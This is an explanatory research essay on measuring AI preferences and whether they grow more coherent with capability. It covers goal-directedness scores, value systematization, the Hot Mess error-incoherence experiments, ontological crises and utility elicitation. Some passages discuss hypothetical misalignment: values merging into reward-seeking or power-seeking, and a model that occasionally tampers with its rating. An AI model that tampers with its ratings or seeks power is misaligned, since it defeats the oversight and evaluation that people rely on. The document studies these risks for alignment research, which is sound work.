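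The trick fails if researchers fix a list of outcomes first. With three outcomes there are three pairs and eight possible sets of strict choices, of which six fit a ranking and two are cycles. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion possible sets of choices, of which only 3.6 million, or about one in ten million, fit a ranking. A system that answered at random would almost certainly fail, so it is informative when a system's choices do fit a ranking. Without such a list, a utility function is credible only if it is much simpler than the behaviour it describes or predicts held-out choices (choices not used to fit it). The function that assigns 1 to whatever happened fails both tests, because it is as long as the record of the behaviour and nobody can write it down until the behaviour is over.

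MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The candidate function assigns +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. A noisy pursuer of this function goes towards the cheese with probability

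P(towards) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β measures how reliably it picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the mouse gets closer to never missing. The value that best predicts this mouse is β = ln 2, which gives exactly 80%. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the mouse took, minus the same quantity for random guessing:

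0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. Doubling the utilities or adding ten to them does not change the score, which is desirable because utility functions have no fixed scale. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how well the utility function predicts behaviour, and this mouse is just as predictable as one that always gets the cheese.

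If nobody knows the function, researchers can search a class of functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues calculated scores for both the true reward and the best-fitting function they could find in a small grid world, where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. Both scores fell towards zero as they made the agent act at random more often. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for the true reward fell, because succeeding at an easy task is weak evidence of trying, but the score for the best-fitting function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward it was optimising. Treating the best-fitting function as the agent's goal would therefore have given a narrower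 goal than the real one.

If the function ranged over the system's own actions, every deterministic system would trivially get the top score, so it must range over other variables, such as the system's position in the grid. A language model's actions are the text it writes, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a model on its own output would reveal little. Researchers would have to score it on the text's effects, and the score could be misleadingly low if they left out the outcome the model was pursuing.

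The score could in principle show whether one function describes a system better as it becomes more capable, but a higher score need not mean more unified preferences. A mouse's score might rise from 0.19 to 0.69 because its eyesight improved, even though it wants cheese just as much as before. Two models could also get the same high score on different functions, so researchers should score the stronger model on the function fitted to the weaker one. The score covers only situations like those in the data, so it doesn't show whether the function would also describe the system in new situations.

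### How scattered values could become one

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how coherence might arise. He defines value systematization as the process by which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and ends up caring mainly about total welfare. The process involves a tradeoff between simplicity, which favours replacing many values with one, and *conservatism*, which favours keeping the values the agent already has. People who become utilitarians give simplicity much more weight than conservatism.

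Ngo expects an advanced AI to begin with a mixture of values linked to what earned reward in training, such as obedience, honesty, curiosity and appearing trustworthy. He thinks its behaviour would be broadly acceptable at first, because extreme misbehaviour would conflict with many of those values. As with the three ways out of the cycle, the starting values do not determine whether systematization then goes well or badly. It could go well if obedience and human morality merge into doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting. It could go badly if obedience and appearing trustworthy merge into getting high reward, or if curiosity and a liking for extra tools merge into gaining power over the world.

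Neural network training is biased towards simple solutions, which could drive systematization, but it also changes a network only a little at a time, which could hold systematization back. A system might also systematize its values by thinking about them, perhaps only after a new situation forces it to. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about how to use power only after winning the election. He also describes an opposite process, *value concretization*, in which values get narrower. For example, an AI that wanted resources in general might come to want only money after further training in settings where money is the only resource.

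One commenter asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would switch to valuing W when it could use W as a shortcut and keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that the old values are often too vague for that. Someone committed to honesty and kindness may have no settled view about what counts as a lie or what to do when honesty is unkind, and a broader value supplies answers. This reply is plausible for vague values but weaker for precise ones. Ngo calls the idea very speculative and says that AI systems have not yet shown clear examples of the analogous process in beliefs, at least at the level of explicit theories.

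If he is right, a more capable system could be easier to describe with one utility function because its values have changed. Ngo describes a person who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, and starts lying whenever it is useful. A researcher who measured only how well some function fitted would see steady improvement, even though the function fitted before the change would fail to predict the lies. The change would probably show up first in choices where the old values conflict, such as whether to tell a harmless lie that would help someone, so researchers should include those choices when they compare the weaker and stronger systems.

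### The Hot Mess experiments

The coherence argument and Ngo's account both predict that capable systems will act more as if they had one goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for evidence in the mistakes that models make. If a model pursues the wrong goal, it should go wrong in the same way each time. If it is a "hot mess", it should go wrong differently on each attempt. They therefore ran each model at least 30 times on every question and split its error into two parts:

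error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, to 1, when its answers vary but their average is right.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, whose models share a design but vary in size up to 32 billion parameters. Much stronger models have appeared since the team did this work in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), as well as SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and the result is checked with unit tests. The team also asked the models about safety-relevant topics, such as being disconnected.

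The clearest trend was that, on every task, errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half but nearly the same accuracy. But telling a model to reason for longer raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence, except in Sonnet 4.

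Model size had no such consistent effect. The team grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Bias fell at about the same rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

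The synthetic experiment comes closest to testing whether one function describes a system better as it grows. Hägele and colleagues built a small optimiser that moves a point step by step towards the minimum of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. They recorded 20,000 of its paths and used them to train transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate its steps. The transformers had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks followed the right path for longer and finished closer to the minimum, but size reduced bias much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over a long sequence.

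Here the objective was known and the same at every size. It better described where the larger networks ended up than where the smaller ones did, even though variance made up a larger share of the larger networks' remaining error. So a utility function can become a better description even as error-incoherence rises. RobertM similarly complains in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that, under this measure, a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias counts as very incoherent, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent. He adds that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, so it is weak evidence about systems that can do what people want but pursue something else.

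The measure also gives a high incoherence score to errors that are rare but consistent, which matters when those errors are dangerous. Suppose a model makes the same wrong choice on a fraction p of attempts and the right choice on the rest. With squared error, one of the measures that the team used, the total error is 2p and the squared bias is 2p², so variance accounts for a share 1 − p of the error. A model that tampers with its rating on one attempt in ten, always by the same method, would have an error-incoherence of 90%. Judged by that figure alone, it would look like a hot mess, but a preference for tampering that it acts on only occasionally could produce the same pattern.

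A member of the team replied to RobertM that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured, which is whether errors agree across repeated attempts, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. In their updated summary, the researchers describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the result about long tasks their most robust. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) criticizes that result, pointing out that a long chain of reasoning can probably make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one. The extra scatter could then come from the questions and be only weak evidence about the models.

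The paper also reports an earlier survey that asked about utility functions directly. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well a single fixed utility function could explain their behaviour. Entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. The survey had few judges and didn't test whether any utility function predicted behaviour, so its result is more an impression that needs explaining than a measurement of coherence.

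Hägele and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt that capable models will become coherent by default. A language model moves from state to state as it writes, and only a vanishingly small part of all possible systems that do this optimise a fixed objective. RobertM replies, in a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare. Training doesn't pick systems at random, and developers are working hard to make models that stay on course through long tasks. This refutes the argument from rarity, but not the more modest claim that errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them.

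None of these results measure preferences, and a model can be consistent across samples without having coherent preferences, or the reverse. A model that chose A over B, B over C and C over A on every attempt would have no variance, but no utility function would fit it. A utility function could fit a model's average choices well even if the model chose the better option only 70% of the time. These results therefore don't contradict Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models give more coherent answers about which outcomes they prefer. The safety questions come closest to measuring preferences. On one about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every sample, though the researchers picked that question because its variance was among the highest.

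Noise of this kind is manageable when a utility function is fitted to answers to short questions, because averaging can recover a steady ranking from erratic choices. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. But a model that acts in the world usually acts once and often cannot undo what it did, so the averaged function may be a poor guide to what it does on a particular occasion. Predictions from short answers also need checking against long tasks, where the noise was greatest. Consistent errors remain a concern too, because the team expects that if developers train a model on a badly specified goal, pursuit of that goal will account for a growing share of the error as the model improves.

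## Choosing the outcomes and the capability levels to compare

Before fitting a utility function, researchers have to decide which outcomes it should rank and what counts as the same system at a higher capability level. A poor choice of either can make preferences look stable when they have changed, or the reverse.

### Ways to vary capability

The proposal is about one system becoming more capable, but the comparisons that span the widest range of ability are between different systems.

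Small agents allow the cleanest test because researchers can change their capability and nothing else. For example, an agent might plan by searching through possible moves, with a reward of 1 placed one step to its left and a reward of 10 placed three steps to its right. It goes left if it searches one or two steps ahead and right if it searches three, though its reward function and its map of the surroundings stay the same. This experiment can't show whether a system's own values survive improvement, because the researchers wrote the reward. It is better suited to testing the method used to infer values. The method fails if it concludes that the agent prefers the smaller reward when the agent's search was too short to reach the larger one.

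Comparing model sizes can be almost as clean if researchers train every network themselves on the same data, as Hägele and colleagues did with their imitators of an optimiser. Commercial model families are harder to compare because developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation), so the small model may be a partial copy of the large one rather than an earlier stage of it. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) compared three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They took 100 outcomes, wrote seven versions of each from worst to best, and set every version against 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. Without reasoning, the smallest model (Nano) passed 25.3% of comparisons, the middle one (Mini) 54.1% and the full-size one 41.3%. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation made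 Mini more coherent than the model it learned from. They have no direct evidence of this, and they acknowledge that distillation makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

Among language models, switching reasoning on comes closest to comparing one system at two levels of capability, because it usually leaves the trained network unchanged and gives it more computation per answer. With reasoning, Nano's pass rate rose to 58.2%, above that of the full-size model without reasoning. But the pass rate of GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with a reasoning switch, fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. Ajayi and colleagues also changed the prompt, telling the models to reply only with a letter when reasoning was off and to take their time when it was on, so the wording may account for part of the difference. The comparison shows whether preferences persist after reflection, which is one of the ways Ngo expects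 scattered values to merge, but not whether they persist after further training.

To follow a single system as it learns, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved at intervals during training. But what the system learns may change its preferences as well as its abilities. This risk is greatest when comparing a checkpoint from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, with one from post-training, in which developers deliberately shape its behaviour. A version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pretrained passed 10.1% of comparisons, while the post-trained version, without reasoning, passed 79.5% of the same comparisons.

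That gap probably exaggerates the difference in preferences. The researchers counted sampled answers for the post-trained model but read probabilities directly from the pretrained one. A tie between two versions counts as a pass, and sampled win rates often tie at 0 or 1, while exact probabilities rarely tie. The pretrained model could therefore fail because of a dip too small to change any sampled answer. A curve with no reversals fitted the pretrained model's win rates about as well as the post-trained model's (0.964 against 0.957, where 1 is a perfect fit). Anyone comparing checkpoints should ask and score the questions the same way for each one.

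Comparisons across releases and developers can include the widest range of models, but they control least for other differences between those models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers. Preference cycles on one set of questions were rarer in more capable models (correlation −0.67) but also in newer ones (−0.69), so the data cannot separate the effect of greater capability from that of newer training methods. Reasoning is another confounder, since only three of the nine models that scored below 30 on the capability index reasoned before answering, while eight of the eleven above 30 always did so or could. On a set of occupational tasks, weak models tended to agree with each other, as did strong models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have had different kinds of training, or that some preferences emerge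 with capability.

Successive releases from one developer differ less than models from different developers do, but the developer may have revised the training specifically to change the preferences that researchers want to track. If two releases have the same utility function, the developer may have trained both towards the same target. Comparing releases gives better evidence about which preferences capable systems tend to end up with than about whether any one system keeps its preferences.

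### Placing models on a scale

Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Wang and colleagues stopped using it because many of their models had saturated it. Once models get nearly every answerable question right, their scores bunch together near the top, and the small gaps between them may reflect faulty questions or chance. A plot of preferences against MMLU would therefore barely separate the strongest models, which matter most for the proposal.

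Wang and colleagues instead used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. Their models scored from 12 to 57 on the index. They repeated the analysis with six other measures, including release date, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the science test GPQA Diamond. Of their 15 correlations with capability, 14 kept the same sign on all six. The choice of measure therefore seems to have little effect on the direction of a trend, though it may affect the trend's strength. Some of the measures lacked scores for four or five of the models.

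The Artificial Analysis index still separated the strongest models in the study, with MiniMax M2.7 at 50, Claude Opus 4.6 at 53 and GPT 5.4 at 57. But scores are comparable only within one version of an index. If the publisher switched to harder tests, a newer and stronger model might score below 57 and appear weaker than GPT 5.4.

A general index can also miss the change in ability that matters. In the tampering example, the system's choice flipped when its chance of success passed 29%, and two models with the same index score could be on opposite sides of that threshold. So researchers should also measure how well each model could bring about the dangerous outcomes on their list.

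### What the function ranks

Descriptions of world states offer the widest range of outcomes, because a sentence can describe anything from a gift to a catastrophe. Mazeika and colleagues used about 500 of them. But a short sentence leaves most of the world unspecified. Ajayi and colleagues told models that each option described "observations about the state of the world" and asked which implied state they would prefer. A stronger model may infer more from the same sentence. If it is told that global poverty has fallen by 10%, it might consider the likely effects on trade or emissions and choose differently from a weaker model with the same values.

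Researchers can also leave the most important outcomes off the list for practical reasons. Ajayi and colleagues needed outcomes whose quality they could vary gradually. Their final 100 include 29 about US politics and none from the original categories of power-seeking and self-preservation. That suits a study of coherence, but anyone checking whether a utility function ranks dangerous outcomes acceptably would have to put those categories back.

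Choices between lotteries over described outcomes can show how strongly a system prefers one outcome to another, which a ranking can't. They can therefore reveal the odds of success at which a system would start to tamper. But weak models may handle probabilities badly. A model that treats 5% and 20% alike will seem to have different utilities from its stronger successor, even if both rank the certain outcomes the same way.

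When the outcomes are tasks, researchers can have the model act on its choice. Wang and colleagues had models choose between two questions or pieces of work and then begin the one they chose. This reduces the worry that a model merely reports respectable preferences, but it limits the utility function to things the model can already do, and so gives up the main advantage that utility functions were supposed to have over observed behaviour. The same task may also be a different outcome for different models. Sorting 160 words might be difficult for one model and merely tedious for another, so a change in how often models choose it need not reflect a change in what they value. How similar two models' preferences appear also depends on the kind of task. The typical rank correlation between them was about 0.79 for types of question but only 0.5 to 0.6 for sectors of occupational work.

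In a simulated environment, the outcomes are states that the researchers built, such as an agent's position in a grid. They can record every state, offer dangerous options without real danger, and work out which action ranks highest under each candidate function. However, researchers can learn little about an agent's preferences outside the grid from its preference for one square over another, and a language model may treat even a realistic simulation as a game or a test. Simulations are most useful for outcomes that also appear in the other domains. For example, researchers could ask a model to rank tampering among other outcomes, offer it gambles involving tampering, and then give it a chance to tamper in a simulation, to see whether the function fitted to its answers predicts what it does.

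### When a system's concepts change

All of these comparisons assume that an outcome means the same thing to the weaker and the stronger system. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) examines what happens if it does not. An agent's *ontology* is the set of states and objects it uses to model the world. If its utility function refers to that ontology and the agent then adopts a better one, the function may no longer be well defined, a problem de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as a fact about moving atoms. In a quantum ontology, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so the agent needs a new way to work out how well it is doing.

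Splits in everyday concepts are a more immediate problem. *The Specification Trap* (2025) imagines a system trained to value transparency, in the sense of explaining its reasoning clearly. Once systems can invent convincing explanations, a clear explanation may or may not be a true one. Suppose a weaker system draws no such distinction and its utility function assigns 10 to giving a clear explanation. A stronger system distinguishes true explanations from invented ones. If the two are equally likely, their utilities could be 10 and 10, or 20 and 0:

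½·10 + ½·10 = 10

½·20 + ½·0 = 10

Utilities of 0 for true explanations and 20 for invented ones also fit, as does any other pair that averages 10. Researchers could not have distinguished these cases by asking about clear explanations in general, no matter how many questions they asked.

The differences appear once the system can choose which kind of explanation to give. Suppose saying nothing has utility 12. At the coarse level, where an explanation has utility 10, all three systems say nothing. When they can choose between a true explanation and an invented one, a system that assigns 10 to each still says nothing. A system that assigns 20 to the true explanation and 0 to the invented one gives the true explanation, and a system with those values reversed gives the invented one. The old function fits all three systems equally well before the split, but only the system that gives the true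 explanation is clearly acceptable.

Asking about a coarse outcome, such as a clear explanation that may be true or invented, can also make constant preferences appear to change. Suppose the system always assigns a utility of 20 to true explanations and 0 to invented ones. If the weaker system expects half of clear explanations to be true, its utility for a clear explanation is 0.5·20 + 0.5·0 = 10. If the stronger system learns that 80% are true, that utility rises to 0.8·20 + 0.2·0 = 16. Researchers who asked only about the coarse outcome would report that the system had come to value explanations more, although only its estimate of how many are true had changed.

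*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that concepts can merge as well as split. If the old utility function assigns 10 and 4 to two outcomes that the stronger system treats as one, no single utility for that outcome can match both values.

De Blanc proposes a way to translate the old utility function into the new ontology. A map gives the probability that a new state corresponds to each old state, and the new state's utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc chooses this map together with a second one from old states to new, adjusting both until each ontology can simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a new state into the old ontology, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect directly in the new ontology. The two ontologies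 should also agree about what the agent will see.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can step left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to be at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. A simple search found a map that matched the two ends with the old ends, and the places next to them with their old counterparts. The map split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old inner places. The right end therefore kept its utility of 1 and everywhere else had 0, as one would hope. If the two old inner places had had utilities of 4 and 8, the new middle place would have had a utility of about 6.

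This method cannot discover the utilities of 20 and 0 in the earlier example, because both finer outcomes correspond to the same old outcome and inherit its utility of 10. More generally, an average of old utilities cannot be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest, so the translation cannot represent an outcome that the stronger system likes or dislikes more than anything its predecessor could conceive of. De Blanc was trying to preserve a goal that designers had chosen, and inheriting the old value is a reasonable default for that purpose. For researchers who want to know what a system prefers, the inherited value is a prediction to test. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and available actions stay the same.

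Defining utility over observations alone could avoid the crisis, because an agent's observations can stay fixed while its ontology changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent that cares only about its observations may manipulate them. Researchers who made the same choice could not express the difference between a true explanation and an invented one that reads just as well.

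### Concepts that carry over

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts will have a translation in another agent's terms. They represent a concept as a *latent variable*, a quantity that an agent uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Their main theorem has three conditions:

1. *Agreement*: both agents assign the same probabilities to the possible observations of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂.
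2. *Mediation*: each agent's latent explains everything that connects the two parts. Given the latent, learning about X₁ tells the agent nothing more about X₂.
3. *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out the first agent's latent, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose the first two conditions hold. Then the first agent's latent is guaranteed to be a function of any latent the second agent uses if and only if the third condition also holds. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies mediation and redundancy a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. Either of two well-separated regions of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one region provides almost no information about the other.

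The second agent's latent explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must determine anything they have in common. That includes the temperature, which can be read from either region. The third condition is also necessary, because the second agent might use the complete state of X₁ as its latent, and the guarantee then holds only if X₁ alone reveals the temperature. The same argument applies to X₂.

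Here the weaker system is the theorem's first agent and the stronger system is the second. If an outcome on the researchers' list is a natural latent for the weaker system, and the stronger system meets the other conditions, then the stronger system's concepts determine whether that outcome has occurred. The old utility function therefore still applies to the stronger system's model of the world. But the stronger system's latent may contain additional distinctions, and the theorem doesn't establish which of them the system cares about. So even a perfect translation doesn't settle the choice between (10, 10) and (20, 0).

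The theorem still applies when there are small errors in mediation and redundancy. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the majority in the first is 0.058 bits (a fair coin flip has 1 bit). The coin's bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

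The agreement condition is harder to meet, since a more capable system usually predicts better. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, the forum version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell grant that the theorems are not always robust when the two agents' predictions agree only approximately, though another version of the theory is. According to *Condensation and Relevance*, a related theory called condensation also requires initial agreement about a few given variables.

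Natural latents also don't exist for everything that matters. A commenter on the forum version observed that people often care about things that typical sensors cannot determine. Whether an explanation is true may be one of these, if neither the text nor the system's later behaviour reveals it. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* describes weaker conditions that guarantee only a probabilistic translation, so researchers would get an average over old outcomes, much as in de Blanc's method. The forum discussion also includes a blunt warning against applying the theory directly to language models.

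Some evidence suggests that different minds converge on similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell cite babies who learn a word from a handful of examples, and neural networks whose internal representations resemble human concepts and one another. Wang and colleagues' data suggest that language models agree on some concepts much more than on others. Their 20 models all labelled the same 514 questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.82 on whether a question was specific to a culture, 0.57 on whether an honest answer would be unwelcome, and 0.30 on whether the question was ambiguous. These differences in labelling affected the measured preferences, and estimates based on each model's own labels correlated at only 0.64 with estimates based on the most common label.

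Before comparing two capability levels, researchers could run a similar check by having both models sort the same concrete cases under the outcomes on the list. Where the models disagree, researchers can replace the coarse description with finer ones and ask the weaker model about those too. If it understands them, its answers may show whether the old 10 combined a 20 and a 0. If it answers at random, there is no earlier preference to compare with the stronger model's, and any claim that the utility function stayed the same should exclude that outcome.

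## Eliciting a utility function from choices between outcomes

Once researchers have chosen a list of outcomes and a set of models, they can fit a utility function to each model's choices between the outcomes. This is called *utility elicitation*. Mazeika and colleagues did this with 500 outcomes, each described in a short sentence. Some are gifts ("You receive a kayak"), some are jobs or hours of work, and others are events in the wider world, from a fall in global poverty to an asteroid impact. The choices are *stated preferences*, meaning that the model is asked which outcome it would prefer and its answer has no consequences.

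### Asking the questions

Each prompt forces a choice between two outcomes, labelled A and B. The researchers ask ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times with them swapped, sampling with some randomness so that the model's answers can vary. If the model picks a kayak over $10 nine times in one order and seven times in the other, the researchers record a probability of 80% (16 of 20 answers) for the kayak.

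Mazeika and colleagues swap the order of the options because models sometimes favour a letter. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A in both orders. With $10,000 on offer it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both orders. The researchers conclude that always answering A is how GPT-4o expresses indifference when it has to pick something. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B in such cases. Averaging over the two orders records these answers as an even split, and across many models the fitted utilities then predicted held-out choices much better.

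That is good evidence that the habit carries little information about the outcomes. It is weaker evidence of indifference, because a model with a preferential gap between money and cars might behave the same way. Thornley's test of adding a small bonus to one option would distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, but the steps from $1,000 to $3,000 to $10,000 are too large to serve as that bonus.

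With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and asking about each one 20 times would take about 2.5 million questions per model. The researchers instead ask about 8,965 pairs, or 7% of the total, and use the answers so far to decide what to ask next:

1. They compare each outcome with two others at random and fit a rough utility function.
2. Among the pairs they have not yet asked about, they look for those with the closest fitted utilities (the lowest 10% of differences) and the least-used outcomes (the lowest 20%).
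3. They ask about up to 500 of these pairs, relaxing the cut-offs or adding random pairs if too few qualify.
4. They fit the function again and return to step 2 until they have used up their budget of pairs.

This works better than picking pairs at random because many pairs are uninformative. Almost any model will prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact, and repeating that question twenty times would not show how the model values a kayak relative to a horse.

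### Turning answers into utilities

Real answers are noisy, so no utility function will match them all. A *random utility model* allows for this by treating the utility of an outcome as something that varies a little from one answer to the next. Mazeika and colleagues use the Thurstonian version, in which each outcome x has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). On each occasion the model chooses whichever option happens to have the higher utility. The probability that it chooses x over y is then

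P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose the kayak has mean 1, the $10 has mean 0, and each has variance 0.5. The difference between the means is 1, and the square root of the summed variances is also 1, so the model chooses the kayak with probability Φ(1), about 84%. If the means stayed the same but each variance were 2, the square root would be 2 and the probability would fall to Φ(0.5), about 69%. Fitting adjusts all 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome, until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the recorded ones. The means then serve as the utilities.

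The Bradley–Terry model is a common alternative that needs only one number per outcome:

P(x over y) = e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(y)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, utilities of 1 and 0 give a probability of about 73%, and reaching 84% takes a gap of about 1.67. The formula for the mouse and the cheese was this model with utilities of β and −β. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models make very similar predictions when all outcomes are equally noisy. If a system chooses A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds (3 to 1 times 3 to 1 is 9 to 1) and predicts A over C 90% of the time. The Thurstonian model with equal variances predicts 91%, a difference too small to detect with 20 answers per pair.

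The Thurstonian model is more useful than Bradley–Terry when some outcomes are noisier than others. An AI system might answer erratically about an outcome because its description is vague, and a separate variance for each outcome lets the fit account for that without moving the outcome's mean. Differences in noise also matter when comparing capability levels, because both methods measure utility relative to noise. If a stronger system has the same preferences as a weaker one but half the noise, every gap in its Bradley–Terry utilities will be twice as large, a change of scale that researchers can remove. But if the stronger system is less noisy about economic policy and not about gifts, only some of the gaps will grow, and the Bradley–Terry utilities will appear to show a change in values.

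In decision theory's von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the distances between utilities come from choices between lotteries. Here they come from how often a model's choice between the same two outcomes changes, so the two kinds of distance may not agree. For example, a model could choose a new car over a used one every time and yet refuse to risk anything for the upgrade.

To check the fit, the researchers set aside some random pairs and predict that the model will prefer the outcome with the higher mean. They call the share of correct predictions *utility model accuracy*. It tests the order of the outcomes but not the strength of the preferences, since 11 answers out of 20 count as a preference just as 20 out of 20 do. GPT-4o scored 92.0%. Mazeika and colleagues' February 2025 preprint gave no baseline, but the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year reports that a program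 that answers A or B at random scored 50.3%. This shows that the method does not find a utility function where there is none.

### Coherence rises with capability

Mazeika and colleagues applied the method to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. (An appendix lists 28 open models, so the set may vary between experiments.) All of them date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than the best models of 2026. The researchers compared each result with accuracy on MMLU, and on every measure of coherence the more capable models did better:

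| Measure | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Decisiveness | 0.87 |
| Preference cycles (log scale) | −0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-out choices | 0.76 |
| Error on lotteries with stated odds | −0.87 |
| Error on lotteries with unstated odds | −0.68 |
| Error in valuing means by their ends | −0.56 |
| Free-form answers that match the top-ranked option | 0.87 |

Decisiveness is the average share of answers that go to the more popular option in each pair. It was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the random program, which scored above 50% because twenty coin flips seldom split evenly. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, but acknowledge that a decisive model could still have arbitrary preferences.

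That is why the paper also looks for cycles, by sampling sets of three outcomes. It reports that the probability of a cycle drops below 1% in the largest models. But in its comparison of GPT-4o with the random program, GPT-4o's figure is −1.61 on a base-10 log scale, or about 2.5%, and the random program's is about 33%. Cycles are therefore rare in strong models, but not below 1% in all of them.

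The lottery tests check whether the fitted utilities work as the theorem requires. The researchers add lotteries to the list of options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and fit a utility to each lottery as they do for any other outcome. They then compare it with the lottery's expected utility. If $100 has a fitted utility of 1.2 and nothing has −0.4, the lottery should have a utility of 0.4, so a fitted value of 0.1 would be an error of 0.3. The errors shrank as models became more capable, from roughly 1.0 to 0.3 in the paper's plot, while the utilities themselves mostly lie between −3 and 3. The distances between utilities inferred from noise therefore agree better with those inferred from lotteries in stronger models, but an estimate of the exact odds at which a system would start to tamper could still be far off.

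In other lotteries, the prompt leaves out the odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be close to the average utility of the individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their chances. The trend was weaker for these lotteries. This test is harder to interpret because a perfectly consistent model will seem to make errors if its estimates of the candidates' chances differ from those the researchers used.

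The experiment on instrumental values tested whether models value some things as means to others. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible endings. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or does not. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of promotion and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%. If promotion is worth 10 and burning out is worth 0, then working hard should be worth 7 and not working hard 2. The researchers found the values for the two endings that best explained all four of a model's utilities and measured the remaining error, which fell as capability rose. When they replaced the odds with unrealistic ones, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the errors were much larger and no longer fell with capability.

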